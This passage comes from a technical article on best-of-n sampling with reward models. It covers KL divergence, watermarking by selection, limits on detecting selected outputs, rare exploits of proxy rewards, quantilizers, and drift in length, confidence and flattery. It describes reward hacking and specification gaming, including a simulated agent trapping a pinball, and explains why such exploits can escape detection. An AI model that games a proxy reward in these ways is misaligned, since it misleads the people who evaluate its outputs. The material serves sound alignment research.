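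In practice, soft selection is sometimes applied to raw scores, and the divergence then also depends on which outputs score well. In *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation*, Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026) built a toy model with eight possible outputs and moved the high scores step by step from its common outputs to its rare ones. The true divergence rose considerably, but the bound from Aminian and colleagues stayed the same because it uses only n, λ and the range of scores.

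Phan and colleagues offer a tighter bound, which can be estimated from a batch of scored candidates by subtracting the entropy of their selection probabilities from log n. For example, if four candidates have selection probabilities of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, the estimate is 0.45 nats. The average estimate over many batches is never below the true divergence, and it is at most log 2 above the limit that the divergence approaches as n grows.

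The KL divergence of ordinary best-of-n depends on which answers score highest only when some answers are common. In the earlier example, where one answer has a probability of 90% and another 10%, the divergence approaches 0.11 nats as n grows if the common answer scores higher, and 2.30 nats if the rare one does. This dependence disappears for long answers that never repeat.

### Selecting by a meaningless score

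Suppose the score is a hash of the text, a number that a fixed program computes from the characters so that two answers differing by one comma get unrelated scores. Ties almost never occur among long answers, so best-of-64 has a KL divergence of about 3.2 nats for them, just as it would with a reward model. But the hash is unrelated to length, style or quality, so the selected answers are practically the same in these respects as other samples from the base model.

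Some watermarking systems use best-of-n selection. *WaterMax* (Giboulot and Furon, 2024) starts from a simple scheme in which a model writes n texts and returns the one that scores highest under a secret key. Anyone with the key can recompute the score and test whether it is suspiciously high. If the test wrongly flags a fraction a of ordinary texts, it catches a watermarked one with probability 1 − (1 − a)^n. For n = 64 and a = 1%, that is 47%. The shift is therefore detectable, but only by someone who can compute the score.

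Giboulot and Furon make detection reliable by selecting the text chunk by chunk. With nine chunks and 15 drafts of each, their theory gives a 96% chance of detection at a false-alarm rate of one in a million. This requires generating as much text as 15 full drafts, whereas selecting among whole texts would require more than three million drafts for the same result. Beirami et al. proved that the divergence of chunk-by-chunk selection is at most the number of chunks times the value given by the usual formula, here 9 × 1.77, or about 16 nats. Whole-text selection would need over 20 million candidates to reach 16 nats. Yet in experiments with Llama 3 8B, the chunk-by-chunk method caused almost no loss of text quality.

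Bahri and Wieting (2024), in *A Watermark for Black-Box Language Models*, tested a similar scheme on 5,233 prompts with a tuned Mistral 7B. When the scheme chose among 32 candidates for each block of up to 50 tokens, the text's perplexity under the original model was 3.67, versus 3.50 for ordinary sampling. A model judge preferred the watermarked text to the model's most predictable answer 47.3% of the time, versus 49.6% for ordinary samples. Their proof that the watermark leaves the distribution unchanged assumes that different phrases' scores are independent. Reusing the key can violate that assumption, which may explain part of these small differences.

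That proof is consistent with a divergence of several nats because the divergence depends on whether the observer has the key. *Distortion-Free Semantic Watermarks for Black-Box Generative Models* (2026) explains, for images, that each candidate has a 1/n chance of being selected if the key is random and the candidates differ enough to get separate scores. A single output therefore has exactly the base model's distribution to someone without the key, and the divergence is zero. For someone with the key, the distribution is heavily skewed towards high-scoring outputs.

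A reward model falls somewhere between a hash and a crude rule such as "longest wins". Part of its ranking follows features that a reader could notice, and part may follow patterns that a reader could not, as with a hash. The KL formula gives the same number for all three.

The KL divergence is also an average over all the batches the model might have written, so it need not describe any particular one. Gao and colleagues print the winning answers to a riddle that asks what is full of holes but still holds water. With 10 candidates, the winner was "A sponge". With 100, 300 and 1,000 candidates, the same muddled answer about a tornado won each time. The value given by the KL formula rises from 3.6 nats at 100 candidates to 5.9 at 1,000, although the winning answer did not change.

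### How surprisal can fall while KL rises

The KL divergence is easily mistaken for a measure of how improbable the winners are. For any winner y,

$$-\log p(y) = -\log p_n(y) + \log\frac{p_n(y)}{p(y)}.$$

Averaging both sides over the winners gives

$$\text{average surprisal under the base model} = H(p_n) + \mathrm{KL},$$

where H(p_n) is the entropy of the winners' distribution, a measure of how varied they are. Selection usually makes winners less varied, and if the entropy falls by more than the KL divergence rises, the winners are more probable on average than ordinary samples. With the hash score the two changes cancel out, so average surprisal stays where it was.

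Selecting for stock phrases makes outputs less anomalous, on average, under the base model. Suppose a model answers a calendar question with "It's 92, hope that helps!" half the time and otherwise uses one of 50 other wordings, each with a probability of 1%. The proxy scores the stock answer highest and all the others equally, and best-of-n breaks ties at random.

| n | Entropy of the winners | KL | Average surprisal |
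|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | 0 | 2.65 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.94 |
| 64 | 0.00 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

As n grows, the distribution of selected outputs moves further from the base model's, while the outputs themselves become more predictable on average. At n = 64, almost every answer is the stock one. A user who asks once sees nothing unusual, but someone who compares a hundred answers would notice the lack of variety.

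Beirami et al. tested their KL divergence estimator on Gemma 2, scoring each output by its log probability under the model itself. The divergence grew with n, even though selecting for probability can only lower the average surprisal of the selected outputs.

The KL divergence and the change in average surprisal can also differ greatly in size. In the last section's example, ordinary answers had an average surprisal of 300 nats, and one answer in 500 fell into a repetitive loop with a surprisal of only 120 nats. If the proxy rewards such loops, 64% of the winners at n = 512 are loops. Average surprisal then drops by about 115 nats, to about 185, although the KL divergence is at most 5.24 nats.

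### Best-of-n compared with reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning also scores the model's answers with a proxy reward model, but it then adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Gao and colleagues ran both methods against the same proxies and found that reinforcement learning required far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach a given proxy score.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" explains that best-of-n searches close to the original model, so its divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning, each update starts from the model produced by the previous one, and without a penalty on divergence, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Adding the penalty let the model reach a higher proxy score at a given divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score. The paper notes that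 this result may depend on the training settings.

Reinforcement learning and best-of-n looked fairly similar when Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score. Reinforcement learning had lower gold scores at first but reached a higher peak. If KL divergence measured overoptimization, reinforcement learning should have had much worse gold scores at the same proxy score. They conclude that KL divergence should not be used to compare the amount of optimization between methods. Some changes to a model increase KL divergence without affecting either score, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal and increase KL divergence only a little.

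The same reasoning applies to strangeness. Consider three systems that all diverge from the same base model by about 5.2 nats:

- Best-of-512 returns unaltered samples from the base model, chosen by score.
- A trained model makes slightly different word choices throughout. At 0.0175 nats per token, a 300-token answer adds up to 5.25 nats, and a reader would probably notice nothing.
- Another trained model behaves exactly like the base model 95% of the time, but in one answer out of twenty it writes the same ten unrelated words, a string with a surprisal of 108 nats.

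Anyone who used the third model for an afternoon would notice something wrong with it. Best-of-512 would practically never return that string, even if the proxy gave it the highest possible score, because the base model would almost never write it.

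## The most anomalous a selected output can be

Best-of-n can only return one of the n outputs sampled from the base model. This limits how often selected outputs can have any rare property, whatever the proxy rewards.

Take any test that either flags an output or doesn't, such as "longer than 800 tokens" or "mentions uranium", and suppose that it flags a share α of the base model's samples. With probability (1 − α)^n, it flags none of the n candidates, and then it can't flag the winner either. Therefore

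$$P(\text{test flags the winner}) \le 1-(1-\alpha)^n.$$

A test that flags a fraction α = 1% of base-model samples can flag at most 3.9% of selected outputs at n = 4, 47% at n = 64 and 99.4% at n = 512. This limit is never more than nα, so best-of-4 can make a property at most four times as common, however bad the proxy is.

Researchers must choose the test before they see the selected output. A typical answer with a surprisal of 300 nats has a probability of about 10^−130, and best-of-n returns an answer like this every time. A test written afterwards to match that exact text would show only that the model rarely produces the same long text twice.

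Selection reaches the limit only if the proxy scores every flagged output above every unflagged one. If the test is unrelated to the proxy, it flags 1% of winners, even at n = 512. If the proxy scores every unflagged output above every flagged one, the winner is flagged only when all n candidates are, which practically never happens at n = 64. A low flag rate among winners therefore does not rule out very strong selection for something else.

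### The best test for selection

Suppose an observer has to decide whether a single output is a best-of-n winner or an ordinary sample. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the most sensitive test at a given false-alarm rate flags the outputs with the highest ratio of probability among winners to probability under the base model. For best-of-n this ratio is nF(y)^(n−1), which always increases with the proxy score, a property that Khalaf and colleagues also use in their proof about how quality changes with n. The best test for selection is therefore the proxy score itself, which reaches the limit exactly, as the watermark test in the previous section does.

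The same argument limits a detector's overall accuracy. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, gives an upper bound on the total variation distance between best-of-n and the base model, which is the largest possible gap between a test's flag rates on winners and on ordinary samples:

$$\mathrm{TV} \le n^{-1/(n-1)} - n^{-n/(n-1)}.$$

If an output is equally likely to be a winner or an ordinary sample, the best guess about which it is will be right with probability (1 + TV)/2. The highest possible AUC is n/(n + 1), the probability that a winner outscores a fresh sample.

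| n | Most winners a 1% test can flag | Best accuracy on a single output | Highest AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.9% | 74% | 0.80 |
| 64 | 47% | 96% | 0.985 |
| 512 | 99.4% | 99.3% | 0.998 |

These limits also hold for detectors based on length, internal representations or human judgment. To reach them, an observer needs access to the proxy and enough base-model samples for the same prompt to know which scores are unusually high.

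Such a test can detect that an output was selected, but not whether it exploits the proxy. Best-of-n changes how often each score occurs, but it doesn't change what outputs with a given score look like. Mroueh's analysis assumes this, and it holds automatically when no two outputs tie. In the calendar example, an answer that gave April 31 days scored 1.7. If three quarters of the base model's answers with scores near 1.7 contain such a mistake, so do three quarters of the winners with scores near 1.7. The test treats the right and wrong answers alike, and telling them apart requires information that the proxy doesn't use, such as a calendar.

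### How far averages can move

Experiments often report the average of some feature, such as length, instead of a flag rate. The formula used earlier for surprisal, ρ times the expected maximum of n standard normal draws, applies to any feature that is jointly normal with the proxy score and has correlation ρ with it. If both are measured in standard deviations from their averages, the feature f can be split into a part that follows the score s and a part ε that is independent of it:

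$$f = \rho s + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\varepsilon.$$

Best-of-n selects only on s, so the average of ε among winners stays at zero and only the first part changes. The average of s among winners is the expected maximum, which is 2.34 at n = 64. This average never exceeds √(2 log n), so it grows very slowly with n.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies the same reasoning to a simplified model of reward hacking, in which the proxy is the true reward plus an irrelevant component. If the two parts are independent and have equal variance, each has a correlation of 0.71 with the proxy. At n = 64, selected outputs then average 1.66 standard deviations above the mean in both true reward and the irrelevant component. True reward still rises with n in this model, which the paper offers as an aid to intuition and not as a realistic description of language.

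A shift in the average can be clear across many winners and still be hard to see in any one of them. The table shows this for n = 64:

| Correlation with the score | Shift in the average (standard deviations) | Winners above the base model's 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1% |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 5% |
| 0.6 | 1.40 | 14% |
| 1 | 2.34 | 47% |

Without the assumption of normality, there is still a general bound:

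$$|\text{shift in the average}| \le \sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}.$$

Mroueh states it for the reward, but it holds for any numerical feature. The proof starts from a general inequality, due to Donsker and Varadhan, which for every λ > 0 gives

$$\lambda \cdot \text{shift} \le \mathrm{KL} + \log \mathbb{E}\, e^{\lambda (f-\mathbb{E} f)},$$

where both expectations are over base-model samples. If the last term is at most λ²σ²/2, dividing by λ gives a shift of at most KL/λ + λσ²/2. This is smallest at λ = √(2·KL)/σ, where it equals σ√(2·KL).

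The condition on the last term, called sub-Gaussianity, means roughly that extreme values of the feature are no more common than under a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For a normal feature, σ is the feature's standard deviation, but for other features it may have to be larger than that. With the KL values from the previous section, the bound is 1.13σ, 2.52σ and 3.24σ for n = 4, 64 and 512. A normal feature that is perfectly correlated with the score comes within 10% of these values.

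Features with heavier tails can move further. Suppose the number of exclamation marks in an answer roughly follows an exponential distribution, with many low values and a few very high ones. If the proxy rewards exclamation marks, their average number at n = 64 rises by 3.74 standard deviations, which exceeds the bound of 2.52. For such features, Mroueh adds a term proportional to the KL divergence, which raises the bound in this example to about 5.7.

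*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) applies a similar inequality to the proxy's error, the amount by which it overrates an output. If the errors lie in an interval of width M, selection can raise the average error by at most M√(KL/2). For a property that an output either has or lacks, M is 1, and at n = 64 the bound is 1.26, which is useless because no share can rise by more than 100 percentage points. For rare exploits, the flagging limit is much more informative.

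### How often a rare exploit wins

Suppose one base-model sample in 1,000 exploits the proxy, and every exploit outscores every other kind of sample. Best-of-n then selects an exploit whenever the batch contains one, which happens with probability 0.4% at n = 4, 6.2% at n = 64 and 40% at n = 512. In general, if unbeatable exploits have a small base rate p, the chance of selecting one reaches 50% at about n = 0.693/p, which is 693 candidates in this example.

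This would be hard to predict from a correlation measured on ordinary samples. If scores are normally distributed and the exploits are the top-scoring 0.1%, the correlation between exploiting and the score is only 0.11. The formula for jointly normal features would predict that 1.1% of winners at n = 512 are exploits, but the true share is 40%. The formula fails because a rare yes-or-no property is far from normally distributed.

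Inspecting samples may not help either. A developer who checks the proxy on 200 ordinary samples has an 82% chance of seeing no exploit. Wahi likewise points out that evaluators in general can agree well with reference labels on ordinary examples and still have errors that become common under optimization.

If the exploit instead scores higher than 99% of base-model outputs but lower than the rest, its chance of being selected is 0.4% at n = 4, 3.5% at n = 64 and 0.4% again at n = 512. The chance rises at first because a larger batch is more likely to contain an exploit, then falls because the batch is also more likely to contain something that scores higher. Drawing more candidates can therefore prevent some exploits from being selected, though the outputs that replace them may be honest answers or higher-scoring exploits.

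The base rate also has to be specific to the prompt. Suppose the average of one in 1,000 comes from a rate of one in ten on 1% of prompts and zero on the others. Exploits can then make up at most 1% of winners overall, but on the vulnerable prompts nearly every winner at n = 64 is an exploit. Those winners are hardly anomalous, because the base model already writes such answers a tenth of the time on those prompts.

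Wahi's paper includes an exact example with five possible outputs, a to e, that shows how much depends on where the proxy's errors lie. The base model writes them with these probabilities, and Wahi considers two different proxies:

| Output | Base probability | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
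| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Proxy A overrates the two outputs that are rarest under the base model, and the average true reward shows the familiar rise and fall as n grows. It rises from 0.31 for a single sample to 0.68 at n = 8, because c, the best output, wins most often. It then falls to 0.35 at n = 64 and 0.12 at n = 512, where e, one of the rare exploits, accounts for 92% of winners.

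Proxy B overrates output a, which is both the worst output and the most common. At n = 4, best-of-n already selects a 94% of the time, and the average true reward has dropped to 0.05. This output exploits the proxy but is the model's least anomalous answer, so no test for rarity would detect it.

At the other extreme, the string of ten unrelated words from the previous section has a surprisal of 108 nats, so best-of-n would need more than 10^46 candidates to have an even chance of selecting it. The same limit applies to excellent answers. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* points out that if the base model seldom writes high-quality answers, best-of-n needs a very large n to match a model that often writes them.

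### Quantilizers and a limit on harm

Jessica Taylor's quantilizers, which pick at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution, are an earlier form of this idea. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) proves that a quantilizer chooses any action at most 1/q times as often as the base distribution does, so the expected value of any cost the proxy overlooks is also at most 1/q times as high. In MIRI's examples, a quantilizer that picks from the top 10% has an expected cost at most 10 times that of the base distribution, and one that picks from the top 1% has an expected cost at most 100 times as high.

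Best-of-n makes any output at most n times as likely, so it has the same guarantee with n in place of 1/q. Suppose the exploit with a base rate of one in 1,000 does $1,000 of damage and nothing else does any harm. The base model then causes an average of $1 of damage per answer. Best-of-64 can cause an average of at most $64, and causes about $62 if the exploit is selected whenever it is among the samples. The guarantee only limits harm relative to the base model, so it offers little protection if ordinary samples are already harmful.

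A quantilizer with q = 1/64 has the same maximum factor as best-of-64, but it can do slightly worse. If the proxy ranks a particular 1% of outputs highest, the quantilizer returns one of them 64% of the time, compared with 47% for best-of-64. The quantilizer samples evenly from the top 1.6% of the distribution, whereas best-of-64 picks from 64 samples, which sometimes include none of that top 1%.

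Carey compared quantilizers with two alternatives, imitating human demonstrations and fully optimizing the proxy, on three simulated tasks. In one of them, a pinball game, players could score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The optimizers gamed the proxy in all three tasks and did worse than the quantilizers. The quantilizers clearly outperformed imitation in one task but did slightly worse in the other two. Carey also showed that quantilizing has the best theoretical guarantee when the proxy can greatly overrate actions but not greatly underrate them. In the opposite case, either imitation or full optimization has a better guarantee.

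Quantilizers also behave poorly in repeated games, according to MIRI's summary. If a system makes many choices in a row, the factor of 1/q can apply to each one.

### Repeated selection within one output

The same thing happens when a program selects continuations while the model is still writing, as WaterMax does chunk by chunk. Suppose it chooses among 16 continuations at each of 20 steps. Each choice can make a continuation up to 16 times as likely, so the whole output can become up to 16^20, or about 10^24, times as likely. Best-of-n on whole outputs would need 10^24 candidates to allow the same factor, yet the stepwise method generates only as much text as 16 complete outputs. Beirami et al. describe this as an exponentially larger effective n. Their bound on the KL divergence is 36.7 nats here, compared with 1.8 for ordinary best-of-16.

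Suppose the base model flatters the user in 10% of steps, independently of the other steps, and the proxy always prefers flattery. An ordinary 20-step output contains two flattering steps on average. Picking the best of 16 whole outputs raises the average to 4.6, and picking the best of 16 continuations at every step raises it to 16.3. Although the base model often writes a flattering step, it would flatter the user in all 20 steps only once in 10^20 outputs. Stepwise selection produces such an output about once in 60.

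Stepwise selection is common in mathematical reasoning. In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) tested a method in which a 7-billion-parameter model proposes several next steps for each partial solution, and a verifier, which is a model trained to score partial solutions, chooses which ones to continue. When the search kept only one of eight proposals at each step, one type of verifier raised the share of grade-school problems solved by more than 20 percentage points over a single ordinary sample. But when the search kept 32 solutions in parallel, the share of problems with at least one correct solution was about 5 points lower than with 32 ordinary samples. On competition problems, it was nearly 30 points lower.

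Yu and colleagues found that in 77% to 89% of the failed searches they analysed, the model had proposed steps that could still lead to the right answer, but the verifier had ranked all of them too low to survive. The study measured whether the surviving solutions were correct, not how unusual they were, so it shows only that a verifier's errors can accumulate over many steps. The flagging limit for whole outputs does not protect against this, because the program applies the verifier's preferences again at every step.

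## Drift in length and style

Many proxies favour features that a simple program can count, such as length, bullet points or bold text. Drift is the difference between such a feature's average among selected outputs and its average among ordinary base-model samples. On its own, drift is weak evidence of an error in the proxy.

### How to measure drift

The first step is to choose the features. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and the double asterisks that produce bold text. Researchers can just as easily count lists, headings and hedges such as "I'm not sure", or compute the share of words that are numerals. They should fix the set of features in advance, because if they test twenty at the 5% level, about one will appear to drift by chance.

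The baseline costs nothing extra, since the n candidates for a prompt are themselves a sample from the base model. It has to include the winner, because the losers alone are a selected group too. With m prompts, the drift in a feature f is

$$\text{drift} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{f(\text{winner}_i)-\bar f_i}{\sigma_i},$$

where the average and the standard deviation σ are those of all candidates for prompt i. If 64 candidates average 210 words with a standard deviation of 60, and the winner has 252 words, that prompt contributes +0.7.

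Comparing answers within each prompt matters because an essay question gets longer answers than a calendar question, regardless of the proxy. For a rare yes-or-no feature, many batches contain no examples, so their standard deviation is zero and comparing percentages is simpler.

### Older experiments

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, compared two reward models that chose among answers from the tuned model Gemma-2-9b-it. They trained the first on ordinary preference data, in which the preferred answer was longer about 60% of the time. For the second, they added pairs that included answers to unrelated prompts, so that features such as length would no longer predict the winner.

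| Reward model | Average length, best-of-8 | Average length, best-of-64 | Win rate against GPT-4, best-of-64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3,072 characters | 2,992 characters | 57.6% |
| Debiased | 1,770 characters | 1,770 characters | 63.0% |

The comparison has no row for unselected answers, so it doesn't show how far selection with each reward model moved the average length. But both sets of answers came from the same base model, and their averages at n = 64 differ by 1,222 characters, so at least one average must have shifted by 611 characters or more. The formula for jointly normal features predicts about 65% more drift at n = 64 than at n = 8, but neither average rose between the two. For at least one reward model, most of the shift must have happened by n = 8 and then levelled off.

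The same team also planted an exploit with a known base rate, the phrase "Sure, here is the response:", which a reader would hardly notice in a chatbot's answer. They added it to 10% of the preferred answers in the training data, then inserted it at random into 5% to 50% of the candidates. The ordinary reward model was more likely to select answers with the phrase than the debiased one was. If 5% of candidates contain the phrase, then by the limit from the previous section, at most 34% of winners can contain it at n = 8 and at most 96% at n = 64.

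Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, found much less drift. They fine-tuned the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on dialogue and on summarization, and selected the best of eight outputs with a DeBERTa-based reward model. Average length barely changed. Models trained directly on preference pairs had similar win rates but produced answers nearly twice as long. The estimated KL divergence did not reflect these changes in length.

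Gui and colleagues also proved that best-of-n gets almost the highest possible win rate for its KL divergence, where the win rate is the chance that the reward model scores a selected output above an ordinary one. That theorem doesn't guarantee a small drift in length. If the reward model scored only length, best-of-8's win rate would still be nearly the highest possible for its KL divergence, but the average length would increase by 1.42 standard deviations. The small change in length in their experiments depended on the reward model and the prompts.

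Larger shifts appear in work by Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, but the team measured them after reinforcement learning, not after best-of-n. They identified five:

- Assistants trained for helpfulness used a list format in about half of their answers, compared with about 8% of the answers in the preference data.
- Summaries trained for quality doubled in length.
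- Those summaries also copied more from the source text.
- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter.
- They also contained fewer numerals.

If a base model used lists in 8% of its answers, best-of-8 could raise the share to at most 49%, while reinforcement learning has no such limit. Best-of-8 would reach 49% only if the proxy scored every list above every other answer.

Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained the same network several times with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each copy into a reward model on the same preferences. In their best-of-n experiments, two reward models from different pretraining runs chose a different winner from 16 candidates more than half the time. Drift measured with one reward model may therefore not carry over to another, even when both were trained on the same data.

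### Current reward models

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested the DeBERTa reward model that Gui and colleagues had used, along with four newer ones at or near the top of a standard leaderboard. Each chose from 64 answers by a tuned Llama model with 1 billion parameters, on 512 chat prompts and 807 grade-school mathematics problems. For every prompt, the team computed the correlation between score and length across the 64 answers, and then averaged over prompts. Multiplying by 2.34, the expected maximum of 64 standard normal draws, turns each correlation into a rough estimate of drift:

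| Reward model | Correlation, chat | Estimated drift, chat | Correlation, maths | Estimated drift, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 0.168 | 0.39 | 0.297 | 0.70 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 | 0.31 | 0.022 | 0.05 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 | 0.21 | −0.024 | −0.06 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 | 0.15 | −0.005 | −0.01 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.14 | 0.030 | 0.07 |

The same calculation for DeBERTa on chat prompts at n = 8 gives a drift of 0.24 standard deviations, which fits the small change in length that Gui and colleagues saw.

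The newer models have little length bias on ordinary candidates, partly because their developers curated the training data to remove it. This curation sometimes overcorrected. Fein and colleagues had a model lengthen correct mathematics answers from an average of 171 words to 477, then paired both the original and the longer version with a wrong answer of ordinary length. DeBERTa chose the correct answer much more often when it was long. Several newer models chose it less often when it was long, so they sometimes rejected a right answer because it was wordy.

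*PIKA* (2025), on synthetic training data, reports a stronger preference for length. Across 5,000 prompts with five candidates each, chosen answers averaged 5,343 characters and rejected ones 4,969. The longest candidate won 30.8% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. If score and length are jointly normal, that rate implies a within-prompt correlation of about 0.3, as high as DeBERTa's on mathematics. The candidates were long (roughly 1,300 tokens), so length bias may depend on the kind of answer as well as on the reward model.

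Correlations between score and length can mislead when pooled across prompts, because they also reflect differences between prompts, which don't affect which answer best-of-n selects. Fein and colleagues tested a published correction that fits a curve of score against length over many prompts and subtracts it. On chat prompts, it cut the average size of the pooled correlation from 0.316 to 0.037, but the average size within prompts rose from 0.103 to 0.116. For Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, the correlation within prompts went from 0.088 to −0.228, so the corrected proxy would select noticeably short answers.

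Researchers still find biases besides length. When Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%, so hedges should become rarer among selected outputs. All five reward models also tended to give higher scores to text that was more typical of Qwen2.5-7B than of other language models, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.37, though these correlations are pooled and may be weaker within prompts. *BiasReducer* (2026) includes a new test set of 1,000 pairs in which people rejected the longer or more heavily formatted answer.

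Some reward model biases favor text that would be conspicuous but that the base model rarely writes. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit in which Skywork-Llama-8B gave higher scores to answers with triple spaces between words or invented quotations from a named official. A judge model disfavored both. Language models hardly ever put three spaces between words, so best-of-n would seldom return such an answer. Invented quotations are probably much more common in ordinary samples, and a reader who doesn't check them may notice nothing odd.

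### One answer and many

The estimated drift in length for DeBERTa on mathematics, 0.7 standard deviations, is practically undetectable in a single answer. An observer who knows the base model's average length and standard deviation for each prompt could flag any answer more than 1.96 standard deviations from the average. This rule would flag 5% of ordinary answers and only about 11% of selected ones. When the observer compares one selected and one ordinary answer to the same prompt, the selected one is longer only 69% of the time.

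Averaging over m answers to different prompts makes the drift easier to detect, because the standard deviation of the average shrinks to 1/√m. The observer now raises the alarm when the average is more than 1.96/√m from zero. To have an 80% chance of detecting the drift, the true shift must exceed this threshold by another 0.84/√m, since a normal variable falls less than 0.84 standard deviations below its mean, or above it, 80% of the time. Therefore

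$$0.7 = \frac{1.96+0.84}{\sqrt m}, \qquad m = \left(\frac{2.80}{0.7}\right)^2 = 16.$$

With 16 answers, the threshold is 0.49 and the expected average is 0.7. The calculation uses the base model's spread of lengths for the selected answers, which is nearly right when the correlation is weak.

Halving the drift quadruples the number of answers needed to detect it. The estimated chat drift is 0.31 for Skywork-Llama-8B, which would take about 80 answers to detect, and 0.15 for Skywork-Qwen-8B, which would take about 340.

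The number of answers an observer needs also depends on the baseline. Without known averages, the comparison takes about 32 selected answers and 32 ordinary ones to the same prompts. If the observer sees answers to a mixture of prompts and has no baseline for each, differences in length between prompts add to the variance. If the standard deviation between prompts is twice that within a prompt, the total variance is five times as large, and the observer needs 80 answers instead of 16. A developer can easily collect that many from logs, unlike a user who asks only one question.

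### Why length is a poor sign of exploitation

Even a clear drift shows only that the proxy's scores are related to length. Longer answers may be better, as in the first calendar example, where the winning answer listed the days in each month. Lamparth and colleagues cite experiments in which two methods of removing length bias more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people preferred the longer answer.

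Wrong answers need not be long, either. Fein and colleagues built their mathematics test by sampling 100 solutions per problem from a tuned Llama model and keeping one right and one wrong. The wrong solutions averaged 184 words and the right ones 171, a difference too small to help much in identifying wrong answers. An exploit can also make answers shorter, as with the summaries that scored well for factual accuracy by leaving things out.

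When the DeBERTa reward model chose among 64 candidates per mathematics problem, its selections were right only 32.8% of the time. Fein and colleagues then removed the direction in the model's internal representation that separated long answers from short ones. The correlation with length fell from 0.297 to almost zero, but accuracy rose only to 36.4%. Most of the wrong selections apparently had a cause other than length bias, and a filter for long answers would have missed them.

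### Does correcting for length move the pressure elsewhere?

A common worry is that a proxy with its length bias removed will reward something else, such as a confident tone. There is reason to expect this in best-of-n, because the remaining features decide the ranking once length no longer affects it.

Suppose a proxy is the sum of quality, length and confidence, all normal with equal variance, and quality is unrelated to the other two. The correction subtracts length from the score. The drift at n = 64, before and after the correction, depends on how length and confidence are related in the base model's answers:

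| Correlation of length and confidence | Quality | Length | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.66 → 1.66 | 0.83 → −0.83 | 0.83 → 1.66 |
| 0 | 1.35 → 1.66 | 1.35 → 0 | 1.35 → 1.66 |
| +0.5 | 1.17 → 1.66 | 1.76 → 0.83 | 1.76 → 1.66 |

In the first row, the correction doubles the drift in confidence, makes the selected answers unusually short and does not improve quality. In the last row, it improves quality and slightly reduces the drift in confidence. The result in the middle row is specific to selection by rank. Lamparth and colleagues solve a similar model for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, in which confidence changes only if it is correlated with length.

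The first row may be the most realistic of the three. Lamparth and colleagues cite evidence that models hedge and elaborate more when they are uncertain, which would make long answers less confident on average. They also analysed 14,375 replies by eight models to people who had described a personal conflict and been judged at fault by other readers. After adjustment for model and prompt, replies that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, so a penalty on length could also favour flattery.

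The best direct evidence comes from training. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model by reinforcement learning against Skywork-Llama-8B, with and without a length penalty, using four random seeds for each setting. With the strongest penalty, answers shortened from 204 tokens to 170, the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at about the level of the untrained model, so the penalty caused the change.

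This only partly supports the worry. The rise in confidence was small, sycophancy did not change significantly, and accuracy on multiple-choice questions held steady. The team did not directly test whether the reward model's preference for confident answers was responsible. They also used only one reward model, one base model and one set of training prompts. And reinforcement learning, unlike best-of-n, can teach a model to write worse answers.

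Length corrections look better in selection experiments. Selecting with the debiased reward model of Liu and colleagues produced much shorter answers that won more often. When Fein and colleagues removed the length direction from all five reward models, average best-of-64 accuracy on mathematics rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. On chat prompts, four of the five did better in a length-adjusted comparison. The exception was AllenAI-Llama-8B, which had already tended to favour shorter answers.

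Despite these gains, some of the selection pressure may have moved to other traits. In the middle row of the table, quality and confidence both rise, which would look like a success in a test that measured only quality. Neither selection experiment measured confidence or flattery in the selected outputs. Lamparth and colleagues recommend running the corrected reward model in best-of-n and reporting the drift in length, confidence and sycophancy. They surveyed 30 papers on correcting such biases, and none had measured the confidence of outputs obtained by optimizing the corrected reward.

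## Outliers in a model's internal representations

Counting words or lists detects only the kinds of drift that researchers chose to count. A reward model computes thousands of numbers for each answer before scoring it, and researchers can use those numbers to look for unusual answers without choosing features first. In one best-of-n experiment, penalizing unusual answers prevented most of the fall in accuracy at large n. It is less clear that the penalty worked because the outputs exploiting the reward model were anomalous.

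### Measuring how far an answer is from the ordinary

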